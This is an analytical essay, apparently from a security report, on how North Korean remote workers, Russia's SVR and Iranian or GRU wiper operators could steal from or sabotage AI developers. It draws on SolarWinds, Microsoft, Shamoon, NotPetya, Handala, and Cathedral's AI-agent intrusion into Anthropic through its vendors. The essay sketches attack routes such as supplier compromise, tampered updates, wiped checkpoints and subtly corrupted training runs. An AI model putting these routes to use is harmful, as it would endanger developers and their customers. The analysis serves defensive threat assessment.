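Most likely, the workers choose where to apply based on money, and some of them steal what they find once they are inside. A worker who applied for the money is still dangerous to an AI company, because the North Korean government can give new instructions to someone who already has access.

In another case from June 2025, the Justice Department charged four North Koreans over the theft of cryptocurrency from two employers. One of them, Kim Kwang Jin, worked for a blockchain company in Atlanta for about fifteen months before he altered its code and took about $740,000. His colleague Jong Pong Ju took about $175,000 from a Serbian company after nine months, having first recommended another member of the team for a job there. Both men waited until their employers had given them projects with access to cryptocurrency.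 A North Korean worker at an AI company could likewise wait for access to model weights before stealing them, and could recommend a colleague for a job there.

### Anthropic's account of the workers

Anthropic, the AI developer that has disclosed the most about these workers, encountered them as customers. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes many accounts through which North Korean workers used its AI model, Claude, to get and keep remote technical jobs. They used it to invent careers, tailor CVs and get help during coding tests. About 80% of the use was consistent with someone already in a job.

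Frontend development, which means building the parts of a website or app that users see, made up 61% of the activity. General programming and scripting made up 26%, interview preparation 10%, and work on the servers behind an app 3%. Anthropic concluded that the workers could not write basic code, fix errors or handle professional messages without Claude.

That conclusion may be too strong. The indictment describes North Korea's workers as highly skilled, and Anthropic could see only those who asked its model for help. Asking for help does not prove that they could not do the work themselves, since many honest programmers now hand routine work to AI. Anthropic's (2025) web summary of the report states without attribution that the workers held jobs at Fortune 500 technology companies, but the full report credits that detail to "public reporting", so it is not an independent finding.

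North Korea used to train these workers for years at its best universities, which limited how many it could send. If AI lets less able people pass interviews and hold several jobs at once, North Korea can apply to many more companies, and some of those will be AI developers or their suppliers by chance alone. Anthropic banned the workers' accounts, but they can use other models for the same work, including open-weight models that no company can switch off.

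### What a hired worker could reach

No frontier AI developer is named as an employer in these cases. But prosecutors identify most victims only by a letter and describe few of them, so the victims could include one.

Salary alone gives the workers little reason to aim for a leading AI company. A Californian software company in the Massachusetts case paid a false employee about $199,000 over fifteen and a half months, or nearly $13,000 a month, which covers the defector's quota. A leading AI company would pay more, but its interviews are harder and it can probably insist on meeting candidates in person. A worker under pressure to earn would do better to take a second ordinary job.

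If a North Korean remote worker did get into an AI company, their access would depend on their job. A frontend developer doesn't need credentials like the deployment token that opened Binance's servers, so they usually couldn't reach the model weights, but they might well read internal documents and discussions about training techniques. Remote workers therefore threaten research secrets more than weights, though North Korea would have to sell such secrets or demand a ransom for them.

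Someone with physical access to an office can get information that a login doesn't provide. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of secretly recording conversations at the company. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), prosecutors say he wrapped a thumb-sized circuit board and microphone in tissue and hid them behind a television in a restricted executive meeting room. He had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025. The company found the device around 30 September, about two days after he allegedly planted it (TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026)).

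He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for 20 January (Constantin (2026), *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). The case has no reported connection to North Korea. Prosecutors have instead mentioned Saudi Arabia, saying that he was in contact with its royal family (CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026)) and that a Saudi military official booked his family's flight out of the United States. His lawyer says the official is a relative by marriage and that the family left over a visa problem. The only charge is intercepting oral communications, which doesn't require that he was working for anyone. Whatever the jury decides, the allegation shows how close an ordinary product engineer can get to executives' conversations.

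North Korea's remote workers never enter the building, so only their American helpers could plant a microphone there. One host in the Massachusetts case was an active-duty member of the armed forces with a Secret clearance. In October 2026 a man with a top secret clearance pleaded guilty to helping North Korean workers get remote jobs, according to Potomac Local News' *Gainesville man pleads guilty in North Korean remote-employment scheme* (2026). These helpers are only known to have assisted with remote work, which is less risky than planting a microphone, but their security clearances did not stop them from taking money to do it.

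An AI developer is easier to infiltrate through its suppliers than directly, and contract programming firms are the easiest route. The developer may never interview a contractor's staff, and has to trust that the contractor checked who they are. Kejia Wang's shell companies posed as small contract programming firms. When a payment service asked him about a deposit in the name of a false employee, he replied that his company had hired the engineer and outsourced him to the client. A developer that uses such a firm could give a North Korean programmer an account on its systems without making any hiring decision itself.

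Data-labelling companies, which pay people to write and grade the examples that models learn from, are a less likely target because the piecework pays too little for someone with a $10,000 quota. Engineers at these companies earn more, and could see what a developer plans to teach its next model or alter the examples.

A North Korean worker with a false identity would do the most damage at a cloud supplier, because the weights sit on its servers whenever customers use the model. A few of its engineers may be able to get closer to the weights than most of the developer's own staff can. But those jobs involve server tasks, which made up only 3% of the work Anthropic saw, and a supplier is likely to give that access to long-serving staff. A North Korean worker is most likely to turn up at a contract programming firm.

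## Russia's break-ins at SolarWinds and Microsoft and the theft of AI research

Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, steals information, whereas North Korea's hackers mostly steal for money. The SVR's hackers, whom security companies call APT29, Cozy Bear, Nobelium or Midnight Blizzard, have stayed inside companies' networks for months before anyone noticed. Between 2019 and 2024 they broke into the software company SolarWinds and then Microsoft, and reached source code at both. An AI developer's code contains much of its research, so these operations are a good guide to how the SVR might try to steal that research.

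### The tampered update at SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their computer networks. The company never established how the hackers got in. *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, published by SolarWinds, lists three likely routes: a previously unknown flaw in another company's product, guessed passwords, or a trick played on an employee. SolarWinds had first dated the suspicious activity to September 2019. The fuller investigation found that the hackers had been inside the company's email and software development systems for at least nine months before October 2019, so the first search had missed about eight months of spying.

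In October 2019 the hackers tested whether they could slip a change into an Orion release. Four months later, on 20 February 2020, they used the method in the real attack. They planted a tool in the automated system that builds the finished program from its source code, and the tool added a backdoor to Orion during the build. The stored source code was unchanged, so a programmer who reread it would have seen nothing wrong. SolarWinds then digitally signed the finished updates, and customers' computers accepted them as genuine.

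Up to 18,000 customers downloaded a tampered version of Orion, but SolarWinds estimates that the hackers used it to break into fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers with no internet connection, where the backdoor could not contact the hackers. According to SecurityWeek, the American government counted nine federal agencies and roughly 100 companies as targets.

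FireEye, the security company that exposed the campaign, described in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) how the hackers chose their victims. The backdoor lay dormant for 12 to 14 days after installation. It then checked for security tools and, if it found none that the hackers wanted to avoid, sent them an encoded form of the victim's network name, which identified the victim. They could shut it down permanently. At the organisations they wanted, they obtained ordinary login credentials and then deleted the backdoor. They connected from internet addresses in the victim's own country and gave their machines names copied from the victim's network.

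In June 2020 the hackers removed their code from SolarWinds' systems as well. FireEye published its findings on 13 December, nearly ten months after the first tampered build and almost two years after the hackers first got into SolarWinds. They had taken staff email from SolarWinds itself, along with files that probably contained source code for Orion and other products.

The backdoor could delete files, switch off services and restart machines, so the SVR could have damaged thousands of networks at once, as Russian military intelligence has done in other operations, but it did not. SolarWinds found the backdoor in none of its more than 70 other products. The *Joint Statement* (2021) from CISA and other American agencies called the operation an intelligence-gathering effort, "likely Russian in origin". The hackers probably held back for practical reasons. Each extra network they entered made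 them more likely to be noticed, and they did not want to read the email of 18,000 organisations.

In April 2021 the United States expelled ten Russian diplomats and sanctioned several Russian technology companies, partly because of the SolarWinds hack. Less than three years later, the SVR broke into Microsoft.

### A forgotten test account at Microsoft

The Microsoft break-in began in November 2023 with password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. One of them worked on an old test account. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise*, the hackers then found an old test application that still had high-level access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They used it to give their own applications permission to read staff mailboxes. This was a much simpler way in than the one at SolarWinds, and it worked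 because Microsoft had not removed access the application no longer needed.

Microsoft's security team detected the hackers on 12 January 2024, according to the company's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024). They had been in Microsoft's systems for six to eleven weeks. Crouse reports in *Microsoft Says State-Sponsored Attackers Accessed Senior Leaders' Emails* (2024) that the same group also targeted the technology company HPE, though the two attacks may be unrelated.

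The hackers read a small share of Microsoft's mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and security and legal staff. At first they were looking for what Microsoft knew about them, according to a company statement quoted in PC Gamer's *Microsoft says Russian state sponsored hackers gained access to a very small*. They had reason to look for this, because Microsoft had published a four-part series about the group after SolarWinds.

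The hackers kept going after Microsoft detected them. The stolen emails contained passwords and similar secrets, some of which Microsoft and its customers had shared with each other, and the hackers tried to use them to get into other systems. In March 2024 Microsoft announced that they had reached some of its source code and internal systems this way (*Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard*, reproduced by Dissent, 2024). It had found no evidence that they had got into the systems it runs for customers. That may reflect Microsoft's defences more than any restraint by the SVR, because the hackers made about ten times as many password-guessing attempts in February as in January, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems*.

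So the SVR stays hidden for as long as that helps it. Once Microsoft had found the hackers, they had less to lose from being noticed, and they kept using what they had already copied. An AI company that discovered them should expect them to keep trying to break in for months afterwards. The SVR also doesn't always get in through a supplier. It reached Orion's users through SolarWinds, a company they trusted, but it got into Microsoft through a weak password.

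### What the SVR would want from an AI company

An AI developer is a trusted supplier. Government departments and large companies paste documents into its models and install its coding agents on staff computers. The SVR broke into SolarWinds mainly to reach its customers, and it would probably see an AI company the same way. Customers' chatbot conversations would also interest the SVR, since they show what officials are working on and what they don't know.

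If Russia broke into an AI developer, it would probably look for information about itself, as it did at Microsoft. AI developers watch for hackers and propagandists among their users, ban their accounts and publish reports about them. A Russian officer who could read the security team's messages would learn which accounts the company had detected and how.

Research is a less certain target. The hackers took source code from both companies, but this is weak evidence that they wanted to copy the products. Code also helps hackers find flaws to exploit, and Microsoft thought they might be using the stolen information to plan further attacks. Medicine provides better evidence. In July 2020 the British, American and Canadian governments accused the same group of trying to steal research on COVID-19 vaccines. Russia was developing its own vaccine and had laboratories that could use the results.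 This precedent suggests that the SVR collects research for Russian industry, at least when the subject matters enough to Moscow and Russians can use the research.

### Why research is harder to guard than weights

A developer can keep its model weights on a few well-protected servers. RAND's standards for protecting weights ban copies on laptops at the second of five security levels and above, which rules out attacks that depend on finding the weights there. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that no developer can confine its research in the same way. Researchers have code on their own machines, write up results in shared documents, discuss them in chat and remember what isn't written down. A thief who wants a training recipe can copy the code, take the document that explains it, or get one of its inventors to describe it.

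Secrecy also makes the research harder to use. A few people can develop a new technique in private, but the lab can't use it until the engineers who train and run the models know about it. Each engineer who learns about it gives hackers another person to trick or computer to infect.

Research also takes up very little storage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a custom training system of tens of thousands of lines of code as an example of a large and complex insight. At 40 characters a line, 50,000 lines come to about two megabytes, a millionth of the size of the two-terabyte model in the earlier example. A connection that would take nine days to transfer that model's weights would transfer the code in about a second. A developer that watches for large transfers therefore has a fair chance of catching a theft of weights but almost no chance of catching a theft of research.

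Stolen weights give a thief one model, which goes out of date, while a better method can improve every model the thief trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who stole it before it was published would have gained no new model to run, but could have made all their later models much more useful.

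Some techniques give an advantage for only a few weeks before others discover them or something better replaces them. A thief therefore gains more from staying inside a developer's systems than from one large theft, and the SVR is good at staying. It could read SolarWinds' email for at least nine months before it tested its method. At the historical rate, the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, so a spy who read an AI laboratory's messages for nine months would be there for more than one halving. The spy would gain less than this suggests, because developers publish many of their techniques.

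### Cathedral's way into Anthropic

In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral showed that an outsider could reach an AI company's internal messages through its suppliers. Anthropic pays researchers who find weaknesses in its systems, and Cathedral used AI agents to look for them under that programme. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), which draws on The Washington Post, reports that Cathedral first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. Its agents then found flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and within 12 hours they had a way in.

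The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Anthropic staff's messages on Slack. Some of those messages discussed advanced AI models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic says the agents did not reach its source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring flagged part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It switched off the affected software until the suppliers had confirmed a fix.

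The two companies disagree about how much this matters. Cathedral called it "a wake-up call for every company in America". Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the consequences for national security, broken the programme's rules and failed to disclose everything it had done. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it has no evidence of anyone else using the flaws. Cathedral says it looked at as little data as it could.

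Cathedral and Anthropic each have an interest in their own version. Cathedral sells security tools to the American government and to companies, and one of its founders, Gavin Kliger, reportedly had a part in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic. Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data. The most useful opinion comes from Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI coding company Cognition, who reviewed Cathedral's draft report at The Washington Post's request. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found a serious problem. He said that every company struggles with the risk from outside applications connected to its systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

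Anthropic's reassurance is convincing about its model weights but much less so about its research. The agents never reached the weights, and nothing in the public account suggests they were close. But meeting transcripts and chat messages are two of the places where staff explain new techniques to each other. It is unclear how much of that discussion the agents could have read. Cathedral says it limited itself, whereas a spy would have kept looking, and Anthropic may keep its most sensitive research in channels the business software could not open.

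The SVR would take longer than the 12 hours Cathedral took, because Cathedral had permission to attack and little reason to avoid setting off alarms. Anthropic's monitoring caught only part of what Cathedral did, and it might detect even less of a slower attack. The SVR has also used this kind of flaw before. At Microsoft, its hackers looked for an application with more access than it needed, and at Anthropic, the agents got in through applications that the company had connected to its own systems. Anthropic is not unusually careless. Yildirim mentions that ethical hackers recently found flaws that exposed the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees.

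### What Russia could do with the research

Skill is unlikely to stop Russia. Computing might, since its developers run mostly on old Nvidia chips and cannot easily buy new ones.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that each year better techniques let the same chips do about three times as much useful training. The computing that leading developers use to train their models grows about fivefold a year. Suppose that the SVR stole every technique an American laboratory invented in a year, and that Sber and Yandex put them all to work at once. Their existing chips would do three times as much useful training as before, but the American laboratory would have the same techniques and five times the computing. The gap in useful training capacity would be five times as large as a year earlier, compared with fifteen times as large without the theft. Stolen research could therefore slow Russia's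 decline relative to the leaders, but it could not close the gap.

China's DeepSeek needed expensive hardware, even though its models came close to the best American ones in early 2025 with about a tenth of the computing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million for its final training run. That figure left out the earlier research and experiments, and analysts estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Sber could probably raise that much money, but it would have trouble finding a supplier allowed to sell it the chips.

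Some research takes far less computing to use. Methods for improving a model after its main training typically need little computing, and a small team can apply them to an open-weight model that someone else paid to train. Other techniques make a finished model run faster on fewer chips, which would suit Russia particularly well. If the SVR does steal AI research for Russian developers, it would probably prefer these methods to recipes for very large training runs. Russian companies could use them on Chinese open-weight models within weeks.

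Russia could also trade stolen research it cannot use to a country with more computing power. China is the obvious partner, and Sberbank's chief executive was there in May 2026 asking about chips. But Chinese developers are only about six months behind American ones, and Chinese intelligence can steal the research itself, so Moscow might not get much in return.

Yildirim reports that in October 2026 US officials feared Chinese hackers, and that the FBI was looking into whether the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI meant to pass information to the Saudi government. These cases did not point to Russia, but Russian theft could still go undetected. The SVR deleted its own backdoor at SolarWinds six months before anyone knew it had existed, and stolen research would be even harder to trace. If a Russian model suddenly improved, its makers could say, perhaps truthfully, that they had copied a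 Chinese one.

The SVR has very likely already tried to break into at least one leading AI developer. These companies have government customers, which drew the SVR to SolarWinds, and files on Russian hackers, which it looked for at Microsoft. Once inside, it would also have reason to steal research, even though Russia could use only part of it. The developer might not be the first to discover the break-in. SolarWinds had been shipping the backdoor in its Orion software to customers for months when the security firm FireEye found it.

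## Destructive attacks under false names, from Shamoon to NotPetya

The SVR used SolarWinds only to spy on a few networks, though it could have wiped thousands. Iranian hackers and Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, have broken into companies to destroy their data with malicious programs called wipers. They usually hide behind a false name, often a front persona, which is an invented group of activists or criminals that claims the attack. The two best documented cases are Shamoon, which hit the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, and NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine in 2017.

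### Shamoon

At 11:08 on the morning of 15 August 2012, a timer set off software that hackers had spread through Aramco's network. More than 55,000 employees were at home, preparing for one of the holiest nights of the Muslim year. The software erased three-quarters of the company's office computers and left a picture of a burning American flag on them, as Perlroth reported in *Details of cyber attack against Saudi energy giant* (2012). Leon Panetta, then the American defence secretary, put the number of ruined machines at more than 30,000.

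It is unclear how the hackers got in. Perlroth's sources suspected an insider because the attackers published a list of the network addresses of thousands of Aramco's computers. But a member of the response team told the podcast Darknet Diaries that the hackers had been inside since April or May, and the podcast's host thought they most likely got in through a phishing email. After three months in a network with no internal barriers, they could have copied the list without an insider's help.

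The attack was probably a response to sabotage and sanctions against Iran. The United States and Israel had sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges with a computer virus called Stuxnet, and in April 2012 a wiper struck Iran's oil industry. According to The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015), a leaked document from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, describes Iran as having learned from the wiper attack. Baldor reported in *Iran hackers behind Gulf oil cyberattacks, U.S. says* (2012) that a former American official gave the latest round of sanctions as the motive.

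A previously unknown group, the Cutting Sword of Justice, claimed the attack and said it was punishing the Saudi royal family for crimes in Syria, Bahrain and other countries. The code contained the words "Arabian Gulf", a name Iranians reject, and Perlroth suggests the attackers planted the phrase to mislead investigators.

Aramco had to shut down its internal network. Staff went back to typewriters and faxes, and the company turned away tanker trucks because it could not process payments, according to CNN's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015). Oil production continued because it ran on a separate network. At the end of August Aramco announced it had restored its main services, but in October employees again lost access to email for several days. Anderson and Sadjadpour put the damage at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars in a Carnegie Endowment report on Iranian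 hacking.

In a speech eight weeks later, Panetta described the attack and warned that Iran was building up its abilities in cyberspace, but he did not connect the two. Officials who blamed Iran did so anonymously, although one told Baldor that the government knew who was responsible. The NSA document, written in April 2013, names Iran, but it was not public until 2015. According to *Shamoon (2012)*, a summary by NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), nobody has identified or caught any of those responsible.

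Attackers used Shamoon again in November 2016, and by January 2017 they had hit Saudi Arabia's energy sector, central bank and civil aviation authority. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) counts at least 22 institutions hit in the January wave, including Sadara, a $20 billion chemical venture between Aramco and the American company Dow. The 2012 attack had brought no public punishment that would have deterred another.

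### NotPetya

No single event seems to have triggered NotPetya. Russia had been backing rebels in eastern Ukraine since 2014, but in *The Subversive Trilemma*, a 2021 study of Russian cyber operations in Ukraine, Maschmeyer found nothing linking the attack to a particular military or diplomatic move.

The GRU hackers known to security companies as Sandworm started work in December 2016. To get into many Ukrainian companies at once, they used M.E.Doc, a popular accounting program made by a Ukrainian firm. At least one of the firm's servers had not been updated since February 2013. By May 2017 the hackers could put their own code into the program's automatic updates. They tested this method with a smaller piece of malware that infected 134 victims. They sent out the NotPetya wiper on 22 June and triggered it on 27 June.

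NotPetya spread on its own from each infected computer to others on its network. It scrambled their disks and displayed a ransom demand, which made the attack look like ordinary crime, but no key could restore the files. The security company Kaspersky published an analysis the day after the attack identifying it as a wiper.

An expert who helped with the recovery estimated that NotPetya disabled 500,000 computers in Ukraine. It reached organisations in 65 countries, including the Danish shipping company Maersk and Russia's own state oil company, Rosneft. Maschmeyer puts the cost to Ukraine at about 0.5% of its 2017 GDP, which would be a little under $600 million. A White House assessment put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. The two figures measure different things, but comparing them suggests that most of the damage fell outside Ukraine, Russia's target.

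Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya within days. The United States and Britain formally did the same in February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack, and the United States imposed sanctions in March. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six GRU officers, who were safe from arrest in Russia.

### Handala and the 2026 war

Iran has continued to use front personas in its war with the United States and Israel, which began on 28 February 2026. On 11 March, employees of Stryker, an American medical equipment maker, tried to log in and saw the logo of a group called Handala. The group claimed to have erased more than 200,000 computers, servers and phones and forced Stryker to close offices in 79 countries (Krebs on Security, 2026). It called the attack retaliation for a missile strike on a school in Iran on the first day of the war, in which at least 175 people died,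 mainly children.

Stryker told its staff that the attack was "severe", but on 12 March it told customers that it had found no sign of malware and that the attack was confined to its internal Microsoft systems (SC Media's *Iran-linked group claims wiper attack and takedown of medical device maker Stryker*). Handala and Stryker could both be telling the truth about the method. Many companies use management software that can erase a lost laptop or phone remotely, and an intruder with an administrator's account could use it to erase every device without malware. The number of devices erased is harder to establish, because Handala benefits from exaggerating the damage and Stryker from playing it down.

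Handala's other claims raise the same problem. Kanchwala's *Iran-Linked Hackers Claim Breach of California Water Systems* reports that Handala published screenshots as proof that it had broken into California water companies, but that none of them confirmed it. The persona gets publicity for attacks that may have done little or nothing.

Iran does little to hide its connection to Handala. *Handala warns of expanded cyber campaign against US critical infrastructure* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, calls the hackers "heroic". In June a Telegram channel close to Iran's Revolutionary Guards named Yahya Hosseini Panjaki as the group's commander, according to Israel National News' *Commander of Handala hacker group eliminated* (2026), which reported him dead. The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions Iran-Linked Hackers Behind Critical Infrastructure Breaches* (2026) reports that in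 August the US Treasury sanctioned hackers linked to Iran's intelligence ministry over break-ins at American infrastructure.

That did not stop the attacks. In December, Stephen's *From FBI chief to US jails* reported that Iran-linked hackers had exposed sensitive data from American jails.

### Hired, encouraged and tolerated

A front persona can be just a name that a state's own officers use. A proxy is a real person or group outside the state that acts for it. In *Projecting Power*, Mannan (2020) lists three reasons why states use proxies: to escape international law, to hide who is responsible, and to fight when the public does not want open war.

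Tim Maurer's book *Cyber Mercenaries* sorts relationships between states and their proxies by how much control the state has, according to Weber's *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations* (2018). Under delegation, the state gives a proxy a task and keeps effective control over it, as the United States does with its contractors. Under orchestration, the state funds or otherwise supports people who already share its aims. Maurer's example is Iran, which in 2012 began coordinating and funding students who had been hacking independently. Under sanctioning, which here means permitting, the state knowingly ignores what its hackers do. Maurer considers this the usual arrangement in the former Soviet Union, where criminals are left alone as long as they attack foreigners. A government can also call on these hackers quickly, as Russia did against Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008.

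NotPetya fits none of these categories. The people American prosecutors charged were active GRU officers, and the outside criminal implied by the ransom note was invented.

Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe relies on real outsiders, many of them amateurs recruited on the messaging app Telegram. In March 2024 a group of young British men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held satellite equipment bound for Ukraine. Their organiser, Dylan Earl, had made contact online with Russia's Wagner mercenary group, and he was sentenced in 2025 to 17 years in prison. Lithuanian prosecutors say a Ukrainian teenager who planted a firebomb in an IKEA shop in Vilnius in May 2024 was promised €10,000 and a used BMW. The prosecutors traced the order to Russian military intelligence.

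These recruits come closest to delegation, since their handlers give them a target and a fee but have little control over them. The recruits do not know how to avoid the police, and they talk on their phones. Handlers lose little when a recruit goes to prison, because they can find another on Telegram, and the police may learn only the handler's username.

### What deniability still buys

Investigators now identify who was behind most large attacks, often quickly. American officials took eight weeks to blame Iran for Shamoon, and did so anonymously. The US government took nearly eight months to formally blame Russia for NotPetya, but the FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft of 29 October 2026 within two days. A false name therefore delays blame less than it used to, but a few days can still matter because a government is most willing to retaliate while the damage is in the news.

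A false name also creates doubt about who was responsible. Anderson and Sadjadpour note that the Shamoon software was crude enough for one person to have written it without a state's help, so the scale of the damage did not show who ordered the attack. Iran's rulers could let some people believe that the Cutting Sword of Justice was responsible while making sure that Saudi Arabia and the United States understood the message. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, told Perlroth that the message was "If you mess with us, you can expect retaliation."

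Doubt about who carried out an attack may also be useful to the victim's side. In October 2012 American officials believed Iran was responsible, but Panetta avoided saying so. A public accusation would have put pressure on the United States to respond on behalf of a Saudi company, when it had itself attacked Iranian centrifuges. The invented activists gave the American and Iranian governments a way to avoid a confrontation.

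It is much harder to show that false names reduce retaliation, because destructive hackers may provoke little response for other reasons. Neither Shamoon nor NotPetya was reported to have killed anyone, and in both cases most of the victims were outside the United States. The SolarWinds operation used no persona and destroyed nothing, but it led to sanctions and the expulsion of ten diplomats within about four months of its discovery. American sanctions for NotPetya came more than eight months after the attack. The comparison is only suggestive, because American agencies were among the victims of SolarWinds and relations with Russia had changed by then.

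Maurer warns that making the consequences of hacking only slightly worse would mostly teach hackers to hide better. That may be true of the SVR, which depends on secrecy, but it fits Handala poorly because Handala wants people to know what it has done.

In the 2026 war, Iran gains little by denying its attacks because it is already under bombardment. Handala's name now works more like a brand, which keeps public attention on the group between attacks and makes a small team look like a popular movement.

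### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, argues that covert sabotage usually disappoints the states that order it. His explanation is what he calls the subversive trilemma. Saboteurs want three things:

- speed, meaning a short time from the start of the operation to its effect
- intensity, meaning severe damage to many targets
- control over the system they have entered and over what happens to it

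Improving an operation's speed, intensity or control tends to worsen the other two. Hackers in a hurry learn less about the target and make more mistakes. Reaching more machines raises the chance that someone notices, and limiting the damage to the right machines takes extra preparation. According to Maschmeyer, an operation can maximise at most two of the three.

The table compares Shamoon with three Sandworm operations from his study.

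| Operation | Preparation | Damage | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamoon, 2012 | Three to four months inside the network | More than 30,000 computers at one company | Did not reach oil production |
| Kyiv power cut, 2016 | 31 months | 202.9 megawatts lost for up to 75 minutes | Software meant to damage equipment failed |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Six months | About 500,000 computers in Ukraine, and victims in 65 countries | Spread far beyond Ukraine, including to Russia |
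| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets | Spread only when people clicked on a fake update |

NotPetya fits the theory well. Sandworm prepared it quickly and aimed for scale, and the security company ESET concluded that Sandworm had underestimated how far it would spread. Days before the attack, M.E.Doc sent its customers an ordinary update, which probably surprised the hackers. Sandworm then spent twice as long on BadRabbit, which used much of the same code, and limited how it spread. BadRabbit did little damage by comparison, but 65% of its victims were in Russia, so the extra care did not give the hackers much control over whom they hit.

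Maschmeyer counts the sanctions and criminal charges after NotPetya as consequences that Russia did not foresee, and notes that Ukraine kept its course towards the European Union. But the consequences for Russia were small. Even if the operation had cost the full $10 million of RAND's OC4 class, the worldwide damage would have been about a thousand times as large. Losing control of an attack hurts a state only if it cares about the bystanders or suffers consequences for harming them. Russia did bear Rosneft's losses, which may be why BadRabbit had reversible encryption and no automatic spread.

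Shamoon is harder for the theory to explain because it was quick, did enormous damage to its target and apparently stayed inside the company. It fits only if the attackers wanted to achieve more than they did. *Targeted Attack Against Aramco Was Aimed to Stop Oil Production* (Gueta, 2012) reports that Aramco's vice president, Abdullah al-Saadan, said their main aim was to stop the flow of oil and gas. If he was right, they failed because production ran on a separate network, which they would have needed more time to reach.

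But al-Saadan had an obvious reason to say that the attackers had failed. Their software left an American flag on every screen, and two weeks after the attack they posted the chief executive's username and password online. They seem to have wanted everyone to see what Iran could do, and they succeeded. The trilemma is much less of an obstacle to a saboteur who wants conspicuous damage and has found a badly defended company than to one who needs a precise result.

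In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Healey (2022) objects that Maschmeyer's theory ignores several factors that make cyber operations more useful than it implies. Maschmeyer replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that these operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. If he is right, hacking would do little for a state that urgently wanted to stop a rival's AI programme, though it could easily be used to embarrass an AI company.

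### Wiping an AI company's computers

Attackers have wiped companies' office systems many times, but an AI developer would be a new kind of target. Iran is the most likely to try it. The Iran-aligned group Handala goes after organisations tied to Israel or the American military, according to Insurance Journal's *Stryker Attack Mirrors Tactics Used in Iran‑Aligned Hacks* (2026). If Stryker, which makes medical equipment, counts as such an organisation, so does an AI company that sells to the Pentagon.

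Iranian hackers may already have access to some of the networks they would want to wipe. AttackIQ, a company that sells security testing, found that Iranian espionage groups pass access to compromised networks to other operators, who use it for destructive attacks. An AI company that finds Iranian spies in its network should not assume the intrusion will stop at spying.

Aramco kept pumping oil because its production did not depend on the office network. An AI company could probably keep serving customers from its data centres, but its researchers work on the laptops and shared documents that a wiper would erase. Their research might stop for two weeks, about as long as Aramco took to announce that its main services were back. Chinese developers are roughly six months behind the Americans, so the leading American company would then lose about a thirteenth of its lead. The attack would therefore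 be much more useful to a state that wanted headlines than to one that hoped to catch up.

A wiper could do lasting harm if it reached every copy of the model weights. The two-terabyte model in the earlier examples would fit on one ordinary hard drive, so a company could easily keep a copy disconnected from any network. But each extra copy is another target for thieves, so a developer worried about both theft by North Korea and wiper attacks by Iran faces an awkward trade-off.

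An AI developer could also be harmed by accident, as Maersk was in 2017, when it lost its computers to a Russian attack aimed at others. Any developer with an office, a supplier or accounting software in a country that Russia is attacking could be hit in the same way.

The GRU might find an AI company more useful for spreading malware to its customers than as a target in itself. AI coding tools run on many companies' computers and update themselves, just as M.E.Doc did. Hackers who could tamper with those updates could send a wiper to every customer, and the customers' staff would have no reason to distrust it. NotPetya shows that the GRU knows how to do this. Nobody has shown that it could do it to a large AI company, which should be far better defended than M.E.Doc's maker, which had left a server without updates for four years.

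### Corrupting a training run

Sabotaging a model during training is conjecture. A large training run takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, and developers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, so they can resume after a fault. A crude attack would use an ordinary wiper to delete all the checkpoints. If hackers had done this halfway through the training of GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million in computing, OpenAI would have lost about $39 million and some weeks of work. That is within the range of Aramco's losses.

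A subtler saboteur would let the training run continue and make a small change to the code or data, so that the finished model was worse and nobody knew why. The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, which made Iran's centrifuges damage themselves while their operators saw normal readings. But the United States and Israel built Stuxnet, not any of the three states here, and it took years. It also escaped from the plant, and an antivirus company in Belarus found it.

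Russia's closest attempt at such precise sabotage, the Kyiv power cut, went badly. Sandworm had spent 31 months on it but overlooked that the system reversed network addresses. Its software sent meaningless commands, and the part meant to damage equipment did nothing. A training system would be at least as unfamiliar, and hackers could not rehearse on a copy without thousands of chips of their own. The developer's engineers would be watching the model's progress closely and could go back to an earlier checkpoint if it stalled.

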